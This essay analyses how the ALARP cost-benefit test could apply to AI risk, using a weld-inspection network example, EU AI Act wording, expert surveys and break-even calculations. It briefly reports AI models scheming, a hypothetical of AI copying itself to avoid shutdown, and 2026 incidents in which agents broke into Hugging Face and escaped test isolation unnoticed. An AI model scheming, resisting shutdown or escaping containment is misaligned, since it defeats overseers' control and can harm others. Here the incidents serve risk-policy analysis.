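### Model risk in weld inspection

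In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) use expected values and the value of information to decide when a company should rely on a complex model, such as a neural network, in safety-critical work. They warn that sophisticated models can create false confidence, citing an official review of the 2008 financial crisis which found that banks had neglected extreme events in their models. Three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation.

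They define model risk as the expected impact of using the model. When there are separate possible states and outputs, this is

R = Σₛ Σₒ Pr(s) × Pr(o | s) × I(s, o)

Here s is the true state of whatever the model examines, o is the model's output, and I is the impact of that output in that state. Benefits count as negative impacts. The company should include existing practice among the options and choose the method with the lowest R.

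In the worked example, a company X-rays welds to look for cracks, porosity (trapped gas) and lack of penetration, where metal is missing from the joint. It can have an inspector examine every image for £350, rely entirely on a neural network, or use a hybrid method, in which an inspector checks the image only if the network reports a crack or lack of penetration. Di Francesco and colleagues assume that the inspector never makes a mistake. They call this unrealistic but chose it as the hardest standard for the network to meet.

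| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

These are expected costs per image, including repairs and later failures. The hybrid method is cheapest for sound welds, but the inspector is cheapest for every kind of defect because a missed defect can be so expensive. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid method is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

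The network's error rates come from a test on 246 images. Di Francesco and colleagues use Bayesian statistics, which combine the test results with a starting assumption, so a perfect score in a small test does not imply a perfect network. Their assumption adds one notional result for each of the four possible answers, so although the network recognised all 60 cases of lack of penetration, the estimated chance of missing this defect is 1 in 64.

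The 1 in 64 chance of missing a lack of penetration determines the result, because an unrepaired one costs £97,500 on average, which adds about £1,500 per image. If the raw test results were used instead, the network would cost £3,000 per image, less than the inspector. Under the paper's assumption, it would need a perfect score on 271 such images before it became cheaper. The average failure cost also depends heavily on rare events, because major failures make up about a quarter of all failures but 62% of the expected cost.

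Di Francesco and colleagues then calculate how much further testing is worth. For 100 images showing lack of penetration, perfect knowledge of the network's reliability would be worth £5,107, so a test that costs more is not worthwhile. For sound welds, more testing is worth nothing because the results would not be expected to change the choice of method. They regard model risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth.

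This is an ordinary cost-benefit test with a disproportion factor of 1. If the failure costs stood for harm to people, British regulators would normally want a higher factor. If cracking is the only defect, the hybrid method is better than the inspector under a factor of 1 when more than 87% of the welds are sound. Under a factor of 3, which counts failure costs three times as much, that threshold rises to 95%. A company whose welds are 90% sound would choose the hybrid method under the published calculation but should keep the inspector under a factor of 3.

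The Bayesian calculation handles the uncertainty from a small test well, but it assumes that future images will resemble the test images. Di Francesco and colleagues warn that conditions may change and recommend monitoring the model. Suppose images from a new site are blurrier, and the network misses 10% of cracks instead of the estimated 4%. Even with a factor of 1, the hybrid method would then be cheaper only if at least about 94% of the welds were sound. Further tests on the old kind of image would not have revealed the higher miss rate.

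## How ALARP appears in proposals for frontier AI

The company in the weld example could test its network on images with known defects and put a price on each kind of mistake. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) can rarely do either for the harms that worry regulators most, such as help with a biological attack. Some researchers nevertheless recommend ALARP for advanced AI, or list it among the rules that developers and regulators might use. None of them gives a number for the disproportion factor.

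### The wording of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to reduce the risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a developer can always add one more precaution.

Their evidence came from medical devices, where European law already used the phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as equivalent to ALARP. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers must reduce risks without considering economics. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. In practice, certifiers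 accepted "state of the art" precautions as sufficient, a term that seemed to mean little more than current good practice in the industry.

Read literally, "as far as possible" is more definite than ALARP, because it requires a company to take every measure that would reduce the risk. But companies do consider cost, so the point at which they actually stop reducing risk stays hidden. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted cost to be weighed against risk openly. They mainly supported the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness, and suggested ALARP as a possible compromise.

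They also thought ALARP suited AI because the permitted disproportion grows with the risk, and AI has a "fat tail" of unlikely but very grave harms. But a very unlikely disaster may leave each person's risk close to the broadly acceptable band, where HSE's disproportion factor can be as low as 1. A separate limit for societal risk could raise the factor, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino do not propose one.

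The Act the EU adopted in 2024 does not mention ALARP. Article 9 uses Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible", but omits Parliament's requirement that providers "reasonably" judge the remaining risk acceptable. The article limits the duty to risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and a court might rely on that word to take cost into account. Otherwise the wording is closer to what Asquith called "physically possible" than to "reasonably practicable".

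For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act instead calls for risk management that is "proportionate to the risks". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the EU's more detailed Code of Practice (2025) requires developers to compare risks with acceptance criteria and include a safety margin. The margin allows for abilities that a model gains after testing or that the tests missed, and for safeguards that users get round. Developers may express their risk estimates as a range of probabilities and losses, or as a word such as "moderate".

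A safety margin makes the developer act sooner, but unlike a disproportion factor, it does not compare the cost of acting with the benefit. "Proportionate" suggests such a comparison, but without the word "gross" it could mean a factor of 1. The £1 million measure with a cost-benefit ratio of 5 would then be optional.

### Risk thresholds and what followed

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that companies and regulators define limits on the probability and severity of harm. They describe ALARP as a common rule for risks that fall between two such limits, but note that critics find it vague and blame it for excessive caution. They explain how to define limits for AI but give no figures.

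They found that most regulators copy limits from other industries or countries, and which limit they copy makes a large difference. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion a year for accidents of the same size, which is 100,000 times stricter. An AI regulator could cite either as a precedent.

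A regulator must also decide which risks to assess together and over what period. The US space industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. It later adopted a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A launch with risks of 80, 5 and 5 in a million would fail under the old rule and pass under the new one. An AI developer that assesses biological, chemical and cyber risks separately may likewise reach a different answer from one that adds them up. Koessler and colleagues suggest a period of 12 months, but point out that this could exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

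They advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were unreliable. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for making a weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the agreement let them define these by capabilities alone.

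Most developers have since done so. Ziosi and colleagues report that capability thresholds mainly show that a harm is possible, and often leave out external factors that affect the risk, such as who might attack. In their 2025 frameworks, some companies treat reaching a threshold as a reason to withhold a model, while others treat it as a trigger for specific safeguards. Under their frameworks, Meta pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic weighs risks against benefits when setting deployment standards. Work on broader limits has also continued. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also cover harms such as deception and discrimination.

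A developer cannot tell from a capability threshold how many deaths a safeguard would prevent. Without that number, the developer cannot calculate a cost-benefit ratio, so even if a regulator fixed the disproportion factor, there would be no ratio to compare it with.

### Severity that seems infinite

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, consider a model with even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of which would appear to be infinite. They say ALARP eases this problem because it lets the "risk owner" deploy the model if further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

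Under the quantified ALARP test, if the harm is infinite, any measure that makes it even slightly less likely has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost can be disproportionate. The developer would have to take every available measure, including not releasing the model. ALARP can excuse the developer only if someone gives the catastrophe a finite value or sets the arithmetic aside. For example, if the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is £2 million, the deaths of 8 billion people come to £16 quadrillion. A safeguard that lowered the chance of this by 1 in a billion would be worth £16 million, and at a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £160 million on it. That limit depends on how much the safeguard lowers the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure.

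Feakins and colleagues also leave out the upper limit that accompanies ALARP in Britain. Without that limit, a developer could deploy a model at any level of risk once further reduction became expensive enough. They say regulators, users and developers need to decide how much remaining risk to tolerate, but not how to settle disagreements among them.

Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A training method called deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept the rest as residual risk. Under ALARP, however, the developer would have to show that the effort needed for a further cut, say from 1% to 0.1%, would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the first reduction does not show that.

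Existing safety cases for AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, have been criticised for concentrating on the moment of deployment. The timing of the assessment can also change what ALARP requires. Suppose that removing dangerous material from the training data would cost £1 million before training, but £100 million afterwards because the developer would have to train the model again. If the benefit is £5 million, and a measure is compulsory unless it costs more than 10 times its benefit, the removal is compulsory before training and optional afterwards. HSE accepts a similar difference between new and old chemical plants, but an AI developer could create the difference itself by postponing the assessment.

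### What the texts leave undefined

Di Francesco and colleagues, by contrast, can calculate an answer because their weld example is narrow. Their definition of ALARP requires a cost to be "disproportionate" rather than "grossly disproportionate", which is consistent with their factor of 1.

| Text | Disproportion factor | Limits | Unit of evaluation | Source of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
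| Fraser and Bello y Villarino | "Gross" and rising with risk; no number | None; regulators and affected groups should help decide | One high-risk system | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | None | Remaining risk must be "acceptable"; no figure | Each hazard and the whole system | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice | None | Acceptance criteria with a safety margin; no common figure | A model's systemic risks | Developer's estimates, which may be qualitative |
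| Koessler and colleagues | "Gross"; no number | A way to set them, but no figures | Regulator or company must define the scenarios, period and area | Models and expert judgement, not yet reliable |
| Feakins and colleagues | "Gross"; no number | None | Each hazard over the system's whole life | Mostly qualitative argument |
| Ziosi and colleagues | None | Open problem | Open problem | Open problem |
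| Developers' 2025 frameworks | No common number | Mostly capability thresholds | Usually one risk at a time | Tests of capability, not of the chance of harm |
| Di Francesco and colleagues | 1 in effect | None | One use of one model | Tests on 246 images |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. Ziosi and colleagues set out only to list problems, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose limits. But none of the current proposals for frontier AI gives developers a complete test for whether they comply with ALARP.

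### Different baselines for marginal risk

Many developers now assess marginal risk, which is the amount a model adds to a risk that already exists. Ziosi and colleagues found that these developers measure the addition against different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

Suppose that without AI, attackers would have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. A company's previous model raised the chance to 3 in 10,000, competitors' models have since raised it to 4 in 10,000, and the company's new model would raise it to 5 in 10,000. A safeguard costing £1 million a year would remove whatever risk the new model adds.

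| Baseline | Added yearly risk | Yearly benefit at a VPF of £2 million | Cost-benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 in 10,000 | £800,000 | 1.25 |
| Company's previous model | 2 in 10,000 | £400,000 | 2.5 |
| Competitors' models | 1 in 10,000 | £200,000 | 5 |

At a factor of 3, the company must adopt the safeguard under the first two baselines but may decline it under the last. Two assessors who agree about the model, the attackers and the factor could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same case by using different baselines, which is inconsistency in the strict sense.

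The argument for the competitors' baseline is that a safeguard on one company's model achieves less if attackers can switch to another's. But suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and either model alone would raise the yearly chance from 1 to 5 in 10,000. A safeguard on only one model then prevents nothing, so neither company has to act. Safeguards on both would cost £2 million a year and bring a benefit of £800,000. The cost is 2.5 times the benefit, so a regulator that assessed the companies together and applied a factor of 3 would require both safeguards. The problem resembles that of the gas detector and the shut-off valve, except that here rival companies control the two parts. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

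A baseline that moves with each release also lets risk build up. If a regulator allows each model to add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk left by the previous one, ten releases can raise that risk from 1 to 11 in 10,000 without any of them failing the test. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They compare marginal risk with a European transport rule, which also uses a moving baseline but requires a new system to be no riskier than the best existing ones.

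A regulator could remove much of this inconsistency by setting one fixed baseline for everyone, even without specifying the disproportion factor. The choice would still be contentious because a baseline from before AI would hold a new entrant responsible for risks that its competitors had already created.

### Working without settled good practice

In Britain, recognised good practice settles most ALARP cases without a calculation. Feakins and colleagues report that frontier AI has no comparable body of established standards from which to derive safety requirements. A developer applying ALARP would therefore have to weigh risk against cost for almost every safeguard, and could argue against almost any of them on grounds of cost.

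Copying the largest AI companies would not reliably fill the gap. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's 2023 announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, which they attribute to competition from OpenAI. HSE does not allow common practice to define the legal standard, but if it did, Google's decision could have lowered that standard.

Regulators also need evidence that a precaution works before they can recognise it as good practice. Ziosi and colleagues report that machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous abilities from a trained model, usually only suppresses them, and that attackers can easily restore them. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. If the £1 million measure were an AI safeguard that lasted one year instead of 20 because attackers defeated it,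 its ratio of cost to benefit would rise from 5 to 100.

Feakins and colleagues suggest developing industry standards for particular hazards, similar to the safety integrity levels that engineers use to specify how much a protective system must reduce a risk. AI companies have safety levels, but they set these themselves. UK banking regulation is more procedural. According to Di Francesco and colleagues, it makes a bank's board accountable for the bank's models and requires independent staff to challenge them continually. An AI regulator could impose similar duties without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, but it would still have to decide how much a developer must spend on reducing the risks that independent staff identify.

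## Whether disagreement over AI catastrophe makes the test undecidable

A regulator needs a probability of catastrophe to set a developer's spending with the quantified ALARP test. Experts' estimates range from one in a million to more than a half, although they do not all concern the same event or period. This disagreement makes the test undecidable only if it changes what the developer would have to do.

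### What the experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the group's fourth survey, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

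In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. The same question in 2023 produced a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% from 1,321 researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The spread matters more here than the average. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything".

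The question has no time limit, and it covers humans permanently losing power as well as extinction, so someone who answers 10% may assign most of that probability to outcomes with few deaths. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it was drawn from.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks a narrower question of its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and members of the public. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by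 then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the probabilities are 1%, 5% and 10%.

Other estimates lie well outside this range. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 FRI tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports much higher estimates from individual researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

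### Whether discussion narrows the gap

In April and May 2023, FRI had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk argue for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven "concerned" participants, all experts in the field, began with a median estimate of 25% for an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) caused by AI by 2100. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, began with a median of 0.10%. By the end the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so the higher was still about 170 times the lower.

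The two groups engaged with each other's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Persuasion had little to do with even the small changes in their estimates. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

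Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was a finding by the evaluation group METR, or a similar body, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The groups differed more in their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

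A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the concerned group had to rely on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history. Another replied that this does not make such arguments more reliable, and that their failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts against them. Neither point settles which number a regulator should use. The groups' forecasts were closer on the wider question of whether AI would cause severe harm, including large falls in population or well-being, over the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

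The study shows that disagreement can persist after long and competent discussion, at least among people chosen because they disagreed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers FRI's larger panel, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions to differences between experts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

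### The break-even probability

Suppose that without a safeguard there is a probability p of a catastrophe that would kill N people, and that the safeguard removes a share r of that risk. It then prevents r × p × N deaths on average. With cost C, disproportion factor F and VPF V as before, the ALARP test requires the safeguard if C is no more than F × r × p × N × V. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

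p* = C / (F × r × N × V)

The developer must adopt the safeguard if p is at least p* and may decline it otherwise.

Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and removes 10% of the risk of extinction. With 8 billion lives at stake and a VPF of £2 million, r × N × V is £1.6 quadrillion. At a disproportion factor of 1, the safeguard breaks even if the probability of extinction is about 6 in 10 million. A delay in development that removes the same 10% but costs £10 trillion in lost output breaks even at about 0.6%, or at about 0.06% if the disproportion factor is 10.

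The table compares the published estimates with these thresholds. The FRI panel's forecasts are for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, so N may be as low as 800 million, which would make each threshold ten times higher. The table uses that minimum for FRI's figures and assumes that each measure works throughout the forecast period.

| Estimate | Probability | £1 billion safeguard, factor 1 | £10 trillion delay, factor 1 | £10 trillion delay, factor 10 |
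|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | Required | Not required | Not required |
| FRI panel, slow progress, by 2030 | 0.08% | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Sceptics in 2023, by 2100 | 0.12% | Required | Not required | Required |
| FRI panel, rapid progress, by 2030 | 1% | Required | Not required | Required |
| FRI panel, rapid progress, by 2100 | 10% | Required | Required | Required |
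| AI Impacts median, no time limit, if all extinction | 10% | Required | Required | Required |
| Concerned group in 2023, by 2100 | 20% | Required | Required | Required |

The disagreement does not affect the verdict on the £1 billion safeguard. It can affect the verdict on the delay, depending on the disproportion factor. At a factor of 1, the sceptics and the concerned group reach opposite verdicts, but at a factor of 10 both would have to require the delay. A regulator could therefore settle this case by fixing the factor at 10, without deciding who is right about AI.

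At a factor of 1, the two groups agree that a measure removing 10% of the risk is required if it costs less than £1.9 trillion and not required if it costs more than £320 trillion, which is several times the world's yearly output. They disagree about measures that cost an amount in between. One of the sceptics told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy. By the formula, this is correct for measures that remove 10% of the risk and cost up to £9.6 trillion, slightly less than the £10 trillion delay.

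The disagreement also affects whether the developer can use cost as a defence. If the concerned group's 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, each person's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 400. That exceeds HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, so the developer would have to reduce the risk or stop. The sceptics' 0.12% gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 64,000, which is within the band where cost can be considered.

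HSE's societal limit would remove this difference if it applied to extinction, but nothing in HSE's reasoning about Canvey Island supports extending it that far. Extending its line from ten and 50 deaths to 8 billion would allow one extinction in 800 billion years, and every estimate in the table is far higher than that.

### How far the result depends on the other inputs

The agreement on the £1 billion safeguard depends on assuming that it removes 10% of the risk. Neither AI Impacts nor FRI reports an estimate of r for any safeguard. With the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, the safeguard passes if it removes as little as 1 part in 19,000 of the risk. With the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million, it has to remove at least 6% to pass.

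Researchers probably disagree about r for a delay as much as they do about p. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. But when AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, only 34% chose a slower one, and the same share chose a faster one. If the answers came from comparable groups, many people who see a high risk do not expect slowing down to help, or think its drawbacks would be too great. Opinion may have moved since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

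The share r can be negative, because a delay by careful developers might let a careless one take the lead. If a delay is equally likely to cut the risk by 10% or to raise it by 10%, r is zero on average and no value of p justifies the delay. If the chances are 55% and 45%, r is 1% on average, and at a factor of 1 the £10 trillion delay breaks even when p is about 6%. The concerned group would still require the delay and the sceptics would still reject it.

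A delay may also lead to deaths by postponing medical advances. If those advances would have saved 2 million people, the break-even probability at a factor of 1 rises from 0.6% to about 0.9%. At a factor of 10, the result depends on how the analyst counts those lives. If the analyst treats them as a cost of £4 trillion, the delay breaks even at 0.09%. If the analyst subtracts them from the lives saved, so that the factor multiplies only the difference, it breaks even at 0.31%. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% lies between the two, so on their estimate ALARP requires the delay under the first method but not under the second. Subtraction is easier to defend, because the first method treats a life lost to AI as worth ten lives lost for want of a medicine.

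The VPF is also uncertain here. The £2 million figure is based on what people in a rich country would pay for safety, but the delay costs £1,250 for each person alive. If the world average VPF were £500,000, the delay would break even at 2.5% with a factor of 1 and at 0.25% with a factor of 10, and the sceptics could refuse it in either case.

Counting future generations has the opposite effect. If the regulator includes 8 trillion future people who might live if catastrophe is avoided, every threshold falls by a factor of 1,000. On the sceptics' estimate, a measure that removes 10% of the risk would then be worth £1,900 trillion, around 20 times the world's annual output. Almost nobody's estimate of the risk would be low enough to excuse the developer. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say governments have a reason not to rely on this argument, because it demands extreme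 sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

If the harm is infinite, p* is zero and every measure that lowers the risk is compulsory. But the test is undecidable when a measure lowers one risk of extinction and raises another. For example, a delay might make an AI catastrophe less likely but also postpone a defence against engineered pandemics. The benefit and the harm are then both infinite, and subtracting one from the other gives no answer, however well the probabilities are known. The test gives an answer again if the loss has any finite value.

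### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that AI will be developed and calculates the level of spending that would be best for Americans alive today. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000.

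In his model a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which either happens or does not at the end of a period. If the person spends x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, α is the effectiveness of spending and N is the number of people who contribute. In the main case δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half and the period is ten years. Jones sets α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

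| Change from the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Twenty years until the risk is realised | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk between zero and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of simulations in which it was best to spend nothing fell to 13%.

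Jones gets the average of 8.1% by working out the best spending in each simulation for someone who knows its inputs, and then averaging the answers. A government that does not know which inputs are correct needs the single amount that does best across all the simulations, which may not be 8.1%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he cannot say exactly what the right number is.

His zeros show where the disagreement about p would matter. By his approximation, spending is worthwhile only if

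ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main case this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were less than a third of 1%, the product would fall below 1 and the best spending would be zero. The sceptics' 0.12% is below that point and the AI Impacts median far above it. With Jones's main assumptions, then, a sceptic should spend nothing, whereas the break-even formula told the same sceptic to pay for the £1 billion safeguard.

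The two results differ mainly because of r. By Jones's formula, the first £1 billion (taking a pound as $1.30) would remove about 0.0016% of the risk, not 10%. Using that share in the break-even formula raises p* from 6 in 10 million to 0.4%. The sceptic could then decline the safeguard at a factor of 1, but not at a factor of 10, where p* is 0.04%. Jones assumed his effectiveness figure, as the example assumed 10%, and no one has measured either. A particular safeguard may be far more effective than general spending, but the developer or the regulator would have to show that it is.

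Jones's comparison with Covid-19 is weaker support. He notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, from 2024, he considered what risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered mortality. Forgone lives matter here again, and counting them could reverse the verdict on a delay without affecting the case for spending on safety research.

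### Smaller harms and the incidents of 2026

Experts disagree much less about smaller harms. FRI's panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Suppose the event would kill 50 people, and a safeguard costing £20 million would remove 10% of the risk. At a VPF of £2 million, the benefit is £6.2 million, £7 million or £3.5 million, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 3.2, 2.9 or 5.7. The choice of factor matters more than the choice of forecaster, because the safeguard would not be required at a factor of 2 but would be required at a factor of 6, whichever group's estimate is used.

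Some smaller harms also leave a record. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and an analyst can check forecasts against later figures. Harm by AI systems acting on their own has a shorter record, most of it from 2026. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. OpenAI and METR later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

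Even a few incidents narrow the range of plausible frequencies. Suppose the industry reports four such escapes in a year. If they happen independently at a constant rate, the true rate is probably between about 1 and 10 a year (a 95% confidence interval). If each escape costs £5 million, and better isolation of test systems would cost £10 million a year and prevent half of them, the ratio of cost to benefit is 1 at the observed rate and between 0.4 and 3.7 across the range. With a disproportion factor of 4, ALARP would therefore require the isolation at every rate in the range. An error of this size is no worse than HSE expects in a chemical plant's risk assessment.

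However, OpenAI's own researchers did not notice the breach while it was happening, so other breaches may be missing from the record. The rate will also change as models become more capable and companies improve their controls. And because these were intrusions into computers, the number of escapes is weak evidence of how many deaths AI might cause.

For the same reason, the incidents cannot settle the probability of extinction. They may still change opinions, since the sceptics in FRI's study said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. The AI Impacts survey and FRI's latest panel results both predate OpenAI's disclosure.

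There is no record of disasters between these incidents and extinction, but their scale can be defined. In a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance that AI will cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years unless developers add safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. If the disaster kills a million people, a safeguard that removes 10% of this risk is worth £20 billion. If it causes $100 billion in losses and no deaths, the same safeguard is worth $1 billion. Uncertainty about what would happen therefore matters more here than any plausible disagreement about the 10%.

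### Whether the probabilities mean anything

A sceptic can argue that probabilities given for human extinction by AI are not estimates of anything, because there are no past cases to count and no one would be left to score the forecast if it came true. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it". In the same answer, he called 10% within a decade not unreasonable.

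Some evidence suggests that respondents' estimates depend on how the question is asked. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The two questions differ, but hardly enough to justify a 56-year gap. The estimates of catastrophe look steadier. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents are randomly assigned one of three versions of the question, and all three had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. These estimates may still be wrong, and the group itself warns that even experts may be inaccurate about an unprecedented risk.

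Repeating an estimate does not add evidence for it either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking language models the AI Impacts question, and its title gives the result. Such models learn from human writing, in which that figure is common, so their answer is not an independent estimate.

The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide to train or release a model. By the break-even formula, a developer that refuses the £1 billion safeguard at a factor of 1 is acting as if the probability of extinction were below 6 in 10 million. It can hardly defend this by saying that nobody knows the probability, because claiming to know that it is so low is also a strong claim.

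The refusal shows at most that the developer puts the whole product F × r × p × N × V below £1 billion. The developer may believe that p is 10% and that the safeguard is useless. It may also reject the formula and follow another rule, such as doing what its competitors do, in which case its choice need not reflect any estimate of p. The reply therefore works against a developer that accepts the test and the other inputs but refuses to discuss p. It does not show that any particular value of p is justified.

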